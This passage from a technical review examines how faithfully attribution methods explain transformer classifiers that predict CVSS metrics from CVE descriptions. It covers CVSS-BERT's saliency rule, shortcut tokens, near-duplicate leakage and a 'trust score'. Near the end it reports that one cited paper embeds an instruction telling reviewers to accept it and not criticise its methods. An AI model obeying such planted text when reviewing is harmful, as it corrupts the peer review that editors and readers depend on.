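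Which method ranks first also depends on how the scores are averaged. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, has the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. But on one model, scores for the question-answering dataset BoolQ range from 1.56 to 2.40, while those for the other four datasets are all below 0.82, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM falls from first place to fourth, behind Value Zeroing (a removal method), raw attention and DeepLIFT.

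### Comparing highlights with known flaws

Source code offers a form of evidence that CVE descriptions lack, because the repair shows which lines contained the flaw. Pintore and colleagues used these lines to check explanations from three transformer models that detect vulnerable functions. Each line has a relevance score between 0 and 1, and each flawed line should have a score of 1. Their alignment measure is

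sum over lines of min(relevance, truth) / sum over lines of max(relevance, truth)

where truth is 1 for flawed lines and 0 for others. A perfect explanation scores 1. The highest average in the study was 0.14. The most accurate detector, CodeT5, had an F1 score of 0.93 but an alignment of only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on whether the explanation came from attention, AttnLRP or integrated gradients.

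One example suggests that the detectors rely on the wrong code. The flaw was a call to strcpy, which copied text without checking its length. The model, trained on the Devign dataset, instead gave high relevance to a nearby call to memcpy. In that training data, memcpy occurs in 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable functions and strcpy in only 36.

The averages are harder to interpret. Suppose a function has 20 lines, one of them flawed, and an explanation gives the flawed line a score of 1 and every other line 0.2. The explanation clearly identifies the flaw, but its alignment is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 0.21. If it gave every line 0.5, its alignment would be 0.05. The study has no random comparison, so it isn't clear how far 0.12 is from chance. The models also received only the first 510 tokens, which truncated about 40% of the vulnerable functions, so the explanations couldn't highlight flaws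 in the missing code.

This test also can't distinguish a bad model from a bad explanation. If a detector relies on memcpy, a faithful explanation must highlight memcpy and will get a low alignment score. Jacovi and Goldberg raise this objection to grading faithfulness with human annotations, and it applies equally when the correct lines come from a repair. Low alignment under all the explanation methods makes it more likely that the detectors are at fault, but confirming this would require deletion tests on the same functions.

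### Which rankings hold up

Raw attention and rollout never come first in the comparisons on transformers. On BERT and DistilBERT they beat chance, so they contain some information. On RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama-2, Han and colleagues found that they performed at or below chance. Achtibat and colleagues also found that rollout did worse than random order on LLaMA 2. However, raw attention and rollout have identical results on every Llama-2 dataset, which is unlikely for two different rankings and may reflect a fault in the code.

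Using the gradient of the chosen class often helps, but the benefit depends heavily on the details of the method. Grad-SAM did about as well as attention from CLS in tests by Eggen and colleagues. In BERT tests by Han and colleagues, its gap was 0.13, compared with 0.23 for raw attention.

Results for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also depend on the version used. The version with fixed attention weights did very well in the studies by Ali, Achtibat, You and their colleagues. Han and colleagues tested three other versions on BERT and found gaps of −0.01, 0.27 and 0.35. Knowing only that a severity model uses "LRP" therefore gives almost no indication of how faithful its highlights are. The same is true of integrated gradients, whose results range from slightly better than attention to no better than chance, even among studies of BERT.

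The order in the middle of the table depends on the model. TIS is behind AttCAT on DistilBERT and ahead of it on RoBERTa, although both models are close relatives of BERT. No general ranking can determine which of these methods is better for a CVSS classifier, particularly since none of these comparisons used vulnerability descriptions. A team can run its own deletion test with fairly little compute. With 500 descriptions of 50 words, nine cut-offs and two directions, testing one method on one metric takes 9,000 forward passes plus the computation for the explanations. Repeating the test with words in random order takes another 9,000 passes, or half that if the evaluator removes words in only one direction.

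### What no attribution method can guarantee

Better tests can identify better methods, but some questions can't be answered reliably from attribution scores alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score that the method would give to that feature's function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

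Two models that each take a single input, x, can have the same attribution score but respond differently to a small change in x. Let the real input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises by 3 per unit until x is 2/3 and then falls by 3 per unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. Completeness requires the score to equal this change in output, so it is 1 for both. Although a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, a reader can't tell the models apart from the score alone.

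Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because A or B can be one term in a model that sums several functions. The general proof relies on the same freedom, since a function can have any shape near the real input and then change between there and the baseline to produce any desired score.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value. Bilodeau and colleagues state that a similar proof works for features with more than a few separate values.
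- The baseline lies at least partly outside the region that the question is about.
- The possible models include enough functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do.

Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at determining whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases, or whether the feature affects the output at all. In the example, a rule that gives the answer "rises" 90% of the time is right about A 90% of the time and about B only 10%. A coin toss, which is right 50% of the time for each, has the same average accuracy.

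So we can't safely infer from a positive score that more of a feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the feature is irrelevant. People do make such inferences, though. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result.

This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained model may behave much better than model B. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for random polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. Their experiments did not include text.

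For a severity classifier, the theorem applies most directly to integrated gradients, because embeddings are continuous and a zero or padding baseline is far from any real description. It doesn't directly cover SHAP on text, which usually treats each word as either present or absent, but similar failures still occur. If either of two redundant phrases is enough to raise the output by 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing only one changes nothing. Conversely, a word in a two-word text has a Shapley value of 0 if adding it lowers the output by 1 when the other word is absent and raises it by 1 when the other is present. Removing that word from the full text still lowers the output by 1.

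Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what can be inferred from their scores as a result. It doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, because they aren't complete. A gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes to the input, but no one can make a change that small to a CVE description. For linear models, most methods give the right answer.

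For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. To test whether a vendor's name affects the Attack Vector prediction, for example, a team can replace the name with another vendor's in 500 descriptions and count how many predictions change. This test doesn't need an attribution method and takes 1,000 forward passes, two for each description.

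## How CVSS-BERT highlights words and what its authors showed

The evidence for CVSS-BERT's scores is much stronger than the evidence for its highlighted words. Shahid and Debar, who presented the system at an IEEE machine-learning conference in December 2021, compared its predictions with expert ratings for 22,963 vulnerabilities but judged the highlights by reading them.

### Training the eight classifiers

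Shahid and Debar randomly split 45,926 NVD records from 2018 to 2020, using half for training and half for testing. Each of the eight classifiers starts from BERT-small, which already has a general model of English from pre-training.

The program pads or cuts every description to 128 tokens, so a condition at the end of a long description can't affect the prediction or appear in the explanation. Most descriptions should fit. *Common vulnerability scoring system prediction based on open source intelligence information sources* (Kühn, Relke and Reuter, 2023) reports a median length of 249 characters in 88,979 NVD entries, with only 5% longer than 746 characters.

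Shahid and Debar trained CVSS-BERT in two stages because the layer that turns the CLS vector into logits starts with random weights. Its early errors are large, and updating the whole network to correct them would destroy much of what BERT learned in pre-training. For the first three epochs (passes through the training data), they kept BERT frozen and trained only the new layer. They then trained both together for another three.

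### How accurate the predictions are

On the test half, accuracy was highest for Attack Complexity, at 96.07%, followed by Scope (95.45%), User Interaction (93.21%) and Attack Vector (91.15%). The three impact metrics came next, with 88.94% for Availability, 87.35% for Integrity and 87.04% for Confidentiality. Privileges Required had the lowest accuracy, at 83.79%.

CVSS-BERT's 96% accuracy on Attack Complexity is less impressive than it looks. As Shahid and Debar point out, 93% of the records have the same value for this metric, so a program that always chose that value would be right 93% of the time. The classifier makes a little more than half as many errors as that program. Kühn and colleagues trained a BERT-small model with the same accuracy on Attack Complexity, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. They describe their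 classifiers as unreliable on the rare value, High.

The scores computed from the predicted vectors were off by 0.73 points on average. They matched the official score exactly for 55.3% of the test records and were less than a point away for 75%. The wrong scores were therefore off by about 1.6 points on average, enough to change a rating from High to Critical.

A predicted score can also be exactly right when the predicted vector is wrong, because different vectors can produce the same score. Shahid and Debar don't report the share of vectors with all eight values right, which would be a better guide for anyone who wants to explain the metrics one by one.

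The random split probably makes all these figures somewhat too high. Dixit and colleagues point out that CVE descriptions often have near-duplicates, sometimes published months apart. A random split puts some of these in both the training and test sets, so the model can get some test cases right by remembering similar training examples.

### The saliency rule

Shahid and Debar considered attention weights but cited the doubts of Jain and Wallace, and followed Bastings and Filippova in preferring saliency. Their rule for the importance of token *i* is

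score_i = ‖∇f_c ⊙ X_i‖₂ = √(sum over k of (g_k × x_k)²)

Here f_c is the logit of the predicted value, X_i is the token's embedding with entries x_k, and g_k is the slope of the logit with respect to x_k. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The display marks the five tokens with the highest scores.

Shahid and Debar print an ordinary dot instead of ⊙ in this formula, but they must mean the entry-by-entry product, because they refer to the norm of "the resulting vector". A dot product would add up the products into a single number, and the norm would only remove its sign. The two versions can rank words very differently, as in the earlier table of two-entry embeddings.

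The choice of embedding also matters, and the paper doesn't specify it, calling X_i only "the embedding vector". If the program uses the sum of BERT's word, position and segment vectors, each token's products almost cancel, as explained earlier, but the rule would still rank tokens by the size of those products.

CVSS-BERT's word scores are never negative, so the display can't separate evidence for the predicted value from evidence against it. This matters in a case reported by Kühn and colleagues, whose model predicted an Attack Vector of Local for CVE-2016-0775 when the correct value is Network. They used integrated gradients and marked positive words in green and negative words in red. "Remote attackers" counted towards Network, but "file" counted strongly against Network and towards Local, so an analyst can see what went wrong. Under CVSS-BERT's rule, "remote", "attackers" and "file"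 could all appear in the same bold type as apparent reasons for Local.

**Contrast.** The rule explains only the logit of the predicted value, so it can't show why the model chose None over Low.

The display marks five tokens whether one word determined the prediction or thirty words each contributed a little. The scores don't add up to the logit or any other meaningful quantity, so a reader can't tell whether the five marked tokens account for most of the prediction or a small part of it.

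A developer can close the first two gaps by summing the products and explaining the difference between two logits. Scores that add up require a different method, such as integrated gradients.

### What the examples show

Shahid and Debar print one example prediction each for Attack Vector, Privileges Required, User Interaction, Confidentiality and Availability, with the top five tokens marked. They don't explain how they chose these five examples, and they give none for Attack Complexity, Scope or Integrity.

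Two of the examples look very good because a human analyst would very likely point to the same words. The description of CVE-2020-9804, a macOS flaw, reads "Inserting a USB device that sends invalid messages may cause a kernel panic." The classifier predicts a Physical attack vector, and "USB device" is among the marked words. In CVE-2019-12773, an attacker has to persuade someone to open a link, and the marked tokens for User Interaction: Required include "convince", "visit" and "crafted link".

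Other marked tokens are harder to justify:

- "Messages" is also among the top five for the macOS flaw, but sending invalid messages doesn't require physical access. Plenty of network attacks do the same.
- "Middle" is marked for Confidentiality: High in an IBM product. It comes from "man in the middle attack", which describes how the attacker gets in. The direct evidence for the metric is that the attacker can "obtain sensitive information".
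- "Windows" is marked for Availability: High in the image viewer XnView. The name of an operating system says nothing about whether the program crashes, while the same sentence contains "denial of service (application crash)".

One odd token out of five doesn't make an explanation wrong. The classifier may use "Windows", in which case a faithful display has to show it. Or the token may matter very little and score high only because of how the rule works. Deleting "Windows" and rerunning the classifier would help decide between these possibilities, but the paper reports no such check.

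An odd token is also easy to justify afterwards. For example, "middle" could pass as evidence about confidentiality because intercepting traffic exposes data. Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*, retrained CVSS-BERT and found "attacker" and "user" prominent for Attack Complexity, which they interpret as relating to how complex an attack is. But nearly every vulnerability description mentions an attacker or a user, and the same words would have seemed just as reasonable for Privileges Required or User Interaction. If almost any result can pass for agreement with expert reasoning, finding agreement is weak evidence.

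### How the token table was built

Shahid and Debar also looked for general patterns. For each metric, they compiled a table of the tokens that the classifier most often associates with each value:

1. Keep only the test descriptions for which the predicted value has a probability above 0.9.
2. Find the five highest-scoring tokens in each description.
3. Put together the lists from all descriptions with the same predicted value.
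4. Count how often each token occurs and report the top ten.

They counted pairs of words in a similar way. A pair counts if its two tokens are next to each other in the text and both are in the top five. They also completed some word pieces to make readable words. These are the first five tokens and the first two pairs for some of the values:

| Predicted value | Single tokens | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
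| Attack Vector: Physical | physical, access, usb, device, allows | physical access, via physical |
| Attack Vector: Local | local, privilege, windows, privileges, file | local attacker, local access |
| Attack Complexity: High | engine, difficult, exploit, vulnerability, script | difficult to, to exploit |
| Privileges Required: None | unauthenticated, remote, attackers, attacker, exploitation | remote attackers, successful exploitation |
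| User Interaction: Required | xss, site, script, cross, crafted | site script, human interaction |

Many of the tokens in the table are ones a security expert would expect, although it also contains vendor names and stock phrases. Shahid and Debar conclude that the tokens agree with expert reasoning, but their procedure leaves out a lot of information that could count against this.

The confidence threshold removes the uncertain predictions, which are the ones an analyst would most want explained. A classifier can be 95% confident and still wrong, so the table mixes reasons for correct predictions with reasons for mistakes.

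Counting also favours common words. Suppose "attacker" occurs in 5,000 of the descriptions with a given prediction and ranks in the top five in 20% of them, for a count of 1,000. "Unauthenticated" occurs in 600 and ranks in the top five in 95%, for a count of 570. The table would put "attacker" first, although "unauthenticated" is far more likely to matter when it is present. This may have happened for Privileges Required, since "attacker" is in the top ten for None, Low and High. A word on all three lists can't explain why the model chose one value over another. Dividing each count by the number of descriptions that contain the word would largely fix the problem.

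The missing signs also make these lists hard to interpret. "Remote" is in the top ten for Attack Vector: Local, and the table presents it as a word associated with Local. It may well be there because it counts against Local in descriptions where other words outweigh it, as "file" did in the example from Kühn and colleagues. "Php" is on the lists for both User Interaction: Required and User Interaction: None. A word that favours one of these two values normally counts against the other, so "php" either favours different values in different descriptions or counts against one of the values it is listed under.

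Some tokens make sense only in context. "Exploit" is listed for both Low and High Attack Complexity, and only the pairs "easily exploit" and "to exploit" (from "difficult to exploit") suggest why. The pairs listed for Attack Complexity also include ". easily" and ". difficult", so the full stop before the word was often among the five most important tokens. A full stop isn't evidence of how hard an attack is, but its position may hold information from the rest of the sentence, or the method may favour punctuation.

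A more basic weakness of the table is that one could make a similar one without any model. Descriptions of physical attacks often contain "physical" and "usb", so counting the typical words for each expert rating would probably also put those words near the top. To show that the table describes what the classifiers learned, Shahid and Debar would have needed a comparison, such as the same procedure with five random content words from each description, or with a model with random weights.

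### How far the evidence goes

Shahid and Debar define interpretability as the ability to determine "the cause and effect relationship" between a model's inputs and its prediction. The paper doesn't test whether CVSS-BERT meets this demanding definition. Testing cause and effect means changing the input, for instance by deleting "USB device" and checking whether the model still predicts a Physical attack vector. The paper has no deletion test, no random highlighting for comparison and no second explanation method.

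Shahid and Debar didn't test the explanations on users either. They write that the highlights are easy for an end-user to make sense of, but that is their own judgement. They also write that the top tokens "often" include terms an expert would choose, but they don't count how often. Two analysts could have marked the relevant words in 200 descriptions without seeing the model's choices. Comparing their words with the model's would have given a percentage, but it would still have measured only plausibility.

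The paper supports the conclusions that small BERT classifiers can predict most CVSS metrics well from descriptions like those they were trained on, and that a simple gradient rule sometimes highlights the phrase an expert would choose. "USB device" probably drove the Physical prediction, because little else in that description points to physical access. But that argument relies on knowing the subject and reading the sentence, so it gives no reason to trust the highlights where the evidence is less obvious, as it often is for Privileges Required. Those are the records for which an analyst needs an explanation. Gradient times input also did worse than plain attention on other BERT classifiers in Chrysostomou and Aletras's test, which is a further reason for caution.

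### How later severity models compare

Researchers have reported smaller errors for later models than for CVSS-BERT, but mostly on random splits. Kühn and colleagues trained DistilBERT on NVD descriptions and on text from the web pages they link to. On a random quarter of the data, the average score error was 0.61, and 62.1% of predicted scores were exact. When they tested the same model on 5,641 descriptions from January to May 2022, all later than the training data, the error rose to 0.81.

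They also trained a second model on descriptions alone and tested each model on the other's dataset. The result suggests how misleading a test can be when it overlaps with the training data.

| Training data | Error on descriptions and web texts | Error on descriptions only | Error on 2022 descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and web texts | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Descriptions only | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

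Each model did far better on the other model's test set than on its own. Kühn and colleagues couldn't find the cause. The most likely cause is that each model's training data contained many of the other's test descriptions, since the advantage disappears on the 2022 records, which were new to both.

Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by training on 2022 and 2023 and testing on 2024. Their fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.85. It got all eight values right for 48.8% of records and exactly one wrong for another 25.5%. The model is much larger and newer than CVSS-BERT, but its error is higher than CVSS-BERT's 0.73 because the test is harder. The choice of split has a similar effect when models predict severity levels. *VLAI* (2025), by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, is a RoBERTa model that predicts Low, Medium, High or Critical directly.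 According to Dixit and colleagues, it reached over 82% accuracy on a random split, while Phi-3.5-mini reached 69.9% on the split by year.

Other comparisons lead to much the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues cite AutoCVSS, a study in which the average error was 0.55 for ModernBERT and 0.61 for GPT-4o with 24 examples in its prompt. GPT-4o is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current language models. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested five families of general-purpose language models on over 31,000 recent CVEs. ChatGPT-5 had the highest precision, but performance varied from metric to metric, and the researchers recommend better descriptions with more context.

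More context would probably help most with Privileges Required, which was the least accurate metric for CVSS-BERT, Kühn and colleagues' DistilBERT (87%) and Phi-3.5-mini. In *Automated Trust-Aware Software Vulnerability Scoring via Explainable Feature Alignment*, Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025) trained eight BERT classifiers on NVD data. These were also least accurate on Privileges Required, with 81% compared with at least 84% on the other metrics.

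Severity is even harder to predict from early reports, such as the bug reports and mailing-list posts that come before a CVE record. Ma and colleagues found that a BERT-small model trained on NVD descriptions had an average error of 0.89 on such descriptions but 1.31 on early reports. Their system, VPre, first removes sentences without security content. It then uses a large language model to predict the four exploitability metrics and a fine-tuned classifier to predict the other four. This reduces the average error on early reports to 0.72.

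The source of the ratings also affects accuracy, which matters now that many records have a score only from a CNA. Miranda and colleagues trained CVSS-BERT separately on NVD and CNA ratings of the same vulnerabilities. Accuracy was 3 to 16 points lower with CNA ratings on all eight metrics. They attribute this to the different habits of more than 200 CNAs and to inside knowledge that never appears in the description. On Attack Complexity, the model trained on CNA ratings was right 80% of the time, but always answering Low would have done at least as well, because about 83% of the CNA ratings in their data are Low. Highlighted words for that metric would therefore explain a model that had learned almost nothing useful from the text.

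High scores need particular care. Phi-3.5-mini gave a score of 9.8 to 20.0% of the 2024 records, while the NVD gave it to only 10.5%. Of the records the model rated Critical, only 48.7% were Critical in the NVD. Highlighting convincing words for each of those Critical ratings would have made the wrong severity level look justified more than half the time.

Dixit and colleagues' simplest baseline, a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, avoids part of the explanation problem. TF-IDF counts the words in a description and gives more weight to rare ones. The baseline predicted the whole vector correctly for 44.1% of the 2024 records, 4.7 percentage points less than Phi-3.5-mini, with an average score error of 0.94. A word's contribution to a logit is its feature value times a learned weight. These contributions have signs, can be compared between None and Low, and add up to the logit apart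 from a constant, so no separate explanation method is needed.

Shahid and Debar rejected an earlier linear model by Elbaz and colleagues because it relies on word counts, which ignore order and context. This is a drawback for phrases like "no authentication required", and a faithful explanation of the cruder linear model doesn't explain BERT's prediction. But a team that has to justify every metric value might reasonably give up a few points of accuracy for exact explanations.

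## Checking whether a severity model reads the right evidence

Highlighted words can be most useful when they look wrong. In Shahid and Debar's table of important tokens for CVSS-BERT, "oracle" is in the top ten for both Privileges Required: High and User Interaction: None. "Cisco" is in the top ten for an Adjacent attack vector, and "intel" for both Adjacent and Physical. A company's name isn't a reason for any of these values, so the classifiers may have learned shortcuts. Attributions can suggest a shortcut, but confirming it requires checking the training data and testing the classifiers on edited descriptions.

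### Vendor names and stock phrases

Vendor and product names carry some real information. *How Context Impacts Vulnerability Severity*, a comparison of NVD ratings from different sources, reports that industrial control systems tend to have higher attack complexity and more restrictive attack vectors than other products. The thesis *A novel transformer-based multi-step approach for predicting common vulnerability severity score* gives its model the identifier of the organisation that submitted the record, and reports an average accuracy of 91.96%. A name becomes a problem when it outweighs what the description states, as in the earlier example of the vendor whose new device had a flaw in its USB port.

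Stock phrases are a less obvious problem. Many word pairs in Shahid and Debar's table look like pieces of one template, and together they spell out a CVSS vector in words.

| Word pairs in the table | Value they are listed under |
|---|---|
| "network access" | Attack Vector: Network |
| "infrastructure where" | Attack Vector: Local |
| "easily exploit" | Attack Complexity: Low |
| "difficult to", "to exploit" | Attack Complexity: High |
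| "low privileged", "allows low" | Privileges Required: Low |
| "high privileged", "allows high" | Privileges Required: High |
| "human interaction" | User Interaction: Required |
| "unauthorized read" | Confidentiality: Low |
| "unauthorized update" | Integrity: Low |
| "partial denial" | Availability: Low |

The template is probably Oracle's, which would also explain why "oracle" is on two of the lists. A sentence in this style might be "Easily exploitable vulnerability allows low privileged attacker with network access to compromise the server." The vendor has already judged the attack complexity, the privileges and the attack vector, so the classifiers only have to turn the vendor's words back into codes. An explanation that highlights "easily exploitable" is plausible and may well be faithful. But a correct prediction for such a record doesn't show that the model could judge attack complexity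 from a technical description of a flaw.

The leak is worse if a description also contains the score or the vector itself, as Oracle's probably do. A quick search of the training data for strings such as "AV:N" can show whether any descriptions contain vectors. CVSS-BERT shows no sign of having relied on printed vectors, since its top tokens include no fragments of them. Its 128-token limit would also have cut off a vector at the end of a long description.

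Two other pairs, "complete dos" (DoS means denial of service) and "frequently repeat", are listed under Confidentiality: None, although they seem to describe a loss of availability. The association makes sense because flaws that only crash a program usually don't reveal data. It could still mislead the classifier when a flaw both crashes a program and reveals data. To test this, an analyst can add "and read all stored files" to such a description and check whether the Confidentiality prediction changes.

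"Contract implementation" is listed under both User Interaction: None and Confidentiality: None. The single tokens for Confidentiality: None include "contract", "balance" and "function", so the phrase probably comes from a batch of very similar records about smart contracts, the programs that manage cryptocurrency tokens. Because the table is based on counts, 200 near-copies of one description could add 200 to the total for each of its top tokens. Counting each group of near-copies once would show more accurately what the classifier uses in general.

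### Near-duplicates and the split by year

Near-duplicates also make a model look too accurate when the data is split randomly, and the effect grows with the number of copies. If a test description has one near-copy, a random half-and-half split like CVSS-BERT's has a 50% chance of putting that copy in the training data. With nine near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the training data is 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8%.

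Dixit and colleagues split their data by year to avoid this. They also set aside a random fifth of the 2022 and 2023 records and used 1,000 of these to choose between saved versions of Phi-3.5-mini. The results for the chosen version show how much easier a random split is.

| Measure | 1,000 random records from 2022–23 | 36,325 records from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct severity level | 76.3% | 69.9% |
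| All eight values correct | 63.9% | 48.8% |
| Average score error | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The 15-point drop in fully correct vectors is too large to be chance alone, since the margin of error for 1,000 records is about 3 points. Near-duplicates are probably not the only cause, because products, types of flaw and rating habits also change from year to year. Choosing the version that did best on these 1,000 records also makes the middle column look slightly too good. Still, a team that had tested only on a random split would have expected nearly two thirds of its vectors to be fully correct, when fewer than half were.

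The *VLAI* model's training data combines several sources, including the NVD, GitHub's security advisories and vendors' own feeds. This creates a further problem because, if two sources describe the same flaw, a random split can put one description in the training data and the other in the test data.

In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed many kinds of vulnerability datasets and found that 49 of the 90 for which leakage between training and test data is relevant never address it. They also cite a study in which up to 68% of training and test pairs were near-duplicates, but that figure is for source code and may be very different for CVE descriptions.

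Splitting the data by year doesn't solve the problem of templates, because if a vendor uses the same wording in 2024 as in 2022, the model can still infer the vendor's judgement from it. It therefore helps to report accuracy separately for descriptions with and without a known template.

### How far word counts go

Dixit and colleagues' word-count baseline shows how much of the task can be done without understanding sentences. It uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It keeps common words that such models often drop, because "not" and "without" can change the meaning of a description. The table shows which of the two systems was right on the 2024 records.

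| System that was right | Severity level | All eight values |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61.3% | 39.7% |
| Only Phi-3.5-mini | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Only the word-count model | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Neither | 24.2% | 46.7% |

The word-count model also got about four fifths of Phi-3.5-mini's fully correct vectors right (39.7 out of 48.8). Good accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence of careful reading, though the overlap doesn't prove that Phi-3.5-mini relies on the same words. Phi-3.5-mini's biggest gains over the word-count model were on Privileges Required (78.8% accuracy, compared with 76.5%) and Confidentiality (84.8%, compared with 82.9%), which depend less on keywords.

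### Descriptions that lack the evidence

Some descriptions contain no evidence for a metric, so the model has to guess. The whole description of CVE-2024-0057 is ".NET, .NET Framework, and Visual Studio Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". Any explanation of a prediction for this record can highlight only product names or the type of flaw.

Accuracy is lower on short descriptions. Phi-3.5-mini got the severity level right for 61.7% of the shortest quarter (up to 194 characters) and 73.9% of the longest. The word-count model had a similar pattern, so the larger model's extra capacity didn't make up for the missing information. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of CVSS ratings from different sources, recommends leaving out very short descriptions or adding details such as the affected products and the conditions for an attack.

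A model can also give the type of flaw more weight than other evidence in the text. CVE-2024-0257 is a heap-based buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in RoboDK, a program for simulating robots. According to the description, the memory corruption "may crash the application". NIST scored it 3.3, with no loss of confidentiality or integrity. Phi-3.5-mini scored it 7.8, with High for all three impacts. All four systems that Dixit and colleagues trained predicted High for Confidentiality and Integrity. They think Phi-3.5-mini had learned to associate this type of flaw with serious harm. That is likely, but they inferred it from reading the description. One could test it by replacing "heap-based buffer overflow" with "error" and running the model again.

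In other cases, the description uses a word in a sense that doesn't bear on the rating. The description of CVE-2024-0001 mentions "a local account intended for initial array configuration" that stays active in a storage product. NIST rated the attack vector Network, but all four systems predicted Local, probably because of the word "local". Here the word describes where the account exists, not where the attacker has to be. An attribution method that highlighted "local" would make this mistake easy to spot.

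In *High Accuracy, Low Understanding*, a master's thesis at the University of Otago, Airey (2026) studied whether transformers read the right evidence, using four attribution methods: integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. Airey found that the models' correct predictions often rely on indirect cues instead of an explicit justification for the CVSS value. Using several methods makes it less likely that this finding is an artifact of one of them.

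However, an indirect cue can be legitimate evidence. Cross-site scripting usually requires a victim to open a page, so "xss" is a reasonable basis for predicting User Interaction: Required when the description gives no further details. It becomes a shortcut if the model still predicts Required when the text states that no user action is needed. Airey attributes much of the disagreement about ratings to descriptions that omit necessary details, which also made people uncertain.

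### Comparing highlights with the official definitions

Checking highlighted words by hand takes time, so Mirtaheri and colleagues tried to automate it with a "trust score" for BERT classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Use integrated gradients to find the most important words for a prediction.
2. Convert these words and the official definition of the CVSS value into embeddings.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each word and the definition, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction.
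4. Select the words with a similarity above a threshold.
5. Combine the average similarity of the selected words with the average for all the words.

The threshold is the third quartile (the value that three quarters of the similarities fall below) plus an "adaptive multiplier" times the interquartile range. The multiplier is the standard deviation divided by that range, so the range cancels out and the threshold is the third quartile plus one standard deviation.

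The final formula is

Trust = α × S_t + β × S_all × (1 − δ_t / δ_all)

S_t and δ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the selected words' similarities, and S_all and δ_all are the same for all the words. The weights α and β add up to 1, with

α = δ_all × S_t / (δ_all × S_t + δ_t × S_all)

The trust score usually depends mostly on the words that pass the similarity threshold, so it can miss a shortcut. Suppose a display highlights ten words, two with similarities of 0.85 and 0.75 and eight with similarities of 0.30. Only the first two pass the threshold, and the trust score is 0.74. Replacing the other eight with vendor and file names that have similarities of 0.05 raises the score to 0.77, even though most of the highlighted words are now irrelevant.

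Mirtaheri and colleagues then removed important keywords from the descriptions and compared classifiers trained on the reduced texts with those trained on the full texts. The table gives the accuracy for four metrics and the trust score for one value of each metric. The trust score here is on a scale up to 100.

| Metric (value for the trust score) | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, keywords removed | Trust, full text | Trust, keywords removed |
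|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (Network) | 0.904 | 0.89 | 70.21 | 25.07 |
| User Interaction (Required) | 0.901 | 0.93 | 75.36 | 53.80 |
| Confidentiality (High) | 0.840 | 0.83 | 89.57 | 13.86 |
| Integrity (High) | 0.870 | 0.80 | 67.26 | 31.49 |

Mirtaheri and colleagues see these results as a warning against relying on accuracy, and the accuracy figures support this view. A classifier can predict Attack Vector almost as well without the keywords, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model uses them. The remaining text must contain other cues that correlate with the labels.

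The drop in the trust score is much weaker evidence. Removing the keywords takes away many of the words that could match the definitions, so the score has to fall even if the new classifier uses the remaining words as well as possible. A faithful explanation of that classifier should highlight other words, which lowers the trust score. The score measures plausibility, as does agreement with human annotations.

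Differences between metrics are also hard to interpret. Availability had an accuracy of 0.902 with the full text, but its trust scores were only 44 to 52. This could mean that the classifier relies on poor evidence, or that descriptions use words like "crash" while the definitions use more formal language.

Mirtaheri and colleagues don't list the words that the second set of classifiers relied on, give the size of the reduced dataset, or explain how they chose the keywords. Because they retrained the classifiers, the results don't show which words the original ones used. The paper also contains an instruction to reviewers to accept it and not to criticise its methodology or novelty, so its peer review is less reassuring than usual.

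### Word lists and rules from SHAP

Two studies used SHAP to identify which words are associated with each CVSS value. Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting CVSS Metric via Description Interpretation*, applied it to DistilBERT and compared the results for differently preprocessed text. *Helping CNAs Generate CVSS Scores Faster and More Confidently Using XAI* criticises their plots for showing only two classes at a time, although Attack Vector has four, and for focusing on the preprocessing instead of the description.

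That second study used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, rather than a transformer. Its inputs were TF-IDF features for up to 10,000 words. The researchers ranked the words for each value by adding up their absolute SHAP scores over about 20,000 test descriptions. "Certificate" ranked first for Attack Vector: Local, with a total of 168.9, although only 31 of its 3,660 occurrences are in records with that value.

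The researchers concluded that SHAP scores need a correction for word frequency, and multiplied each score by the share of the word's occurrences that belong to the class. For "certificate", this gives 168.9 × 31 / 3,660 = 1.4. "Intel" then ranked first, with a score about five times as high as any other word's.

But the original ranking may have been right about the model. Adding up absolute values removes the signs, so "certificate" could be important because it counts against Local in the thousands of descriptions where it occurs with another value. XGBoost also has a feature for every word in its vocabulary, including words that aren't in the description, so SHAP can give a word a score for being absent. Multiplying by frequency mixes what the model does with what is common in the data, and can hide a word the model uses. "Intel" is still worth checking because it is a vendor name.

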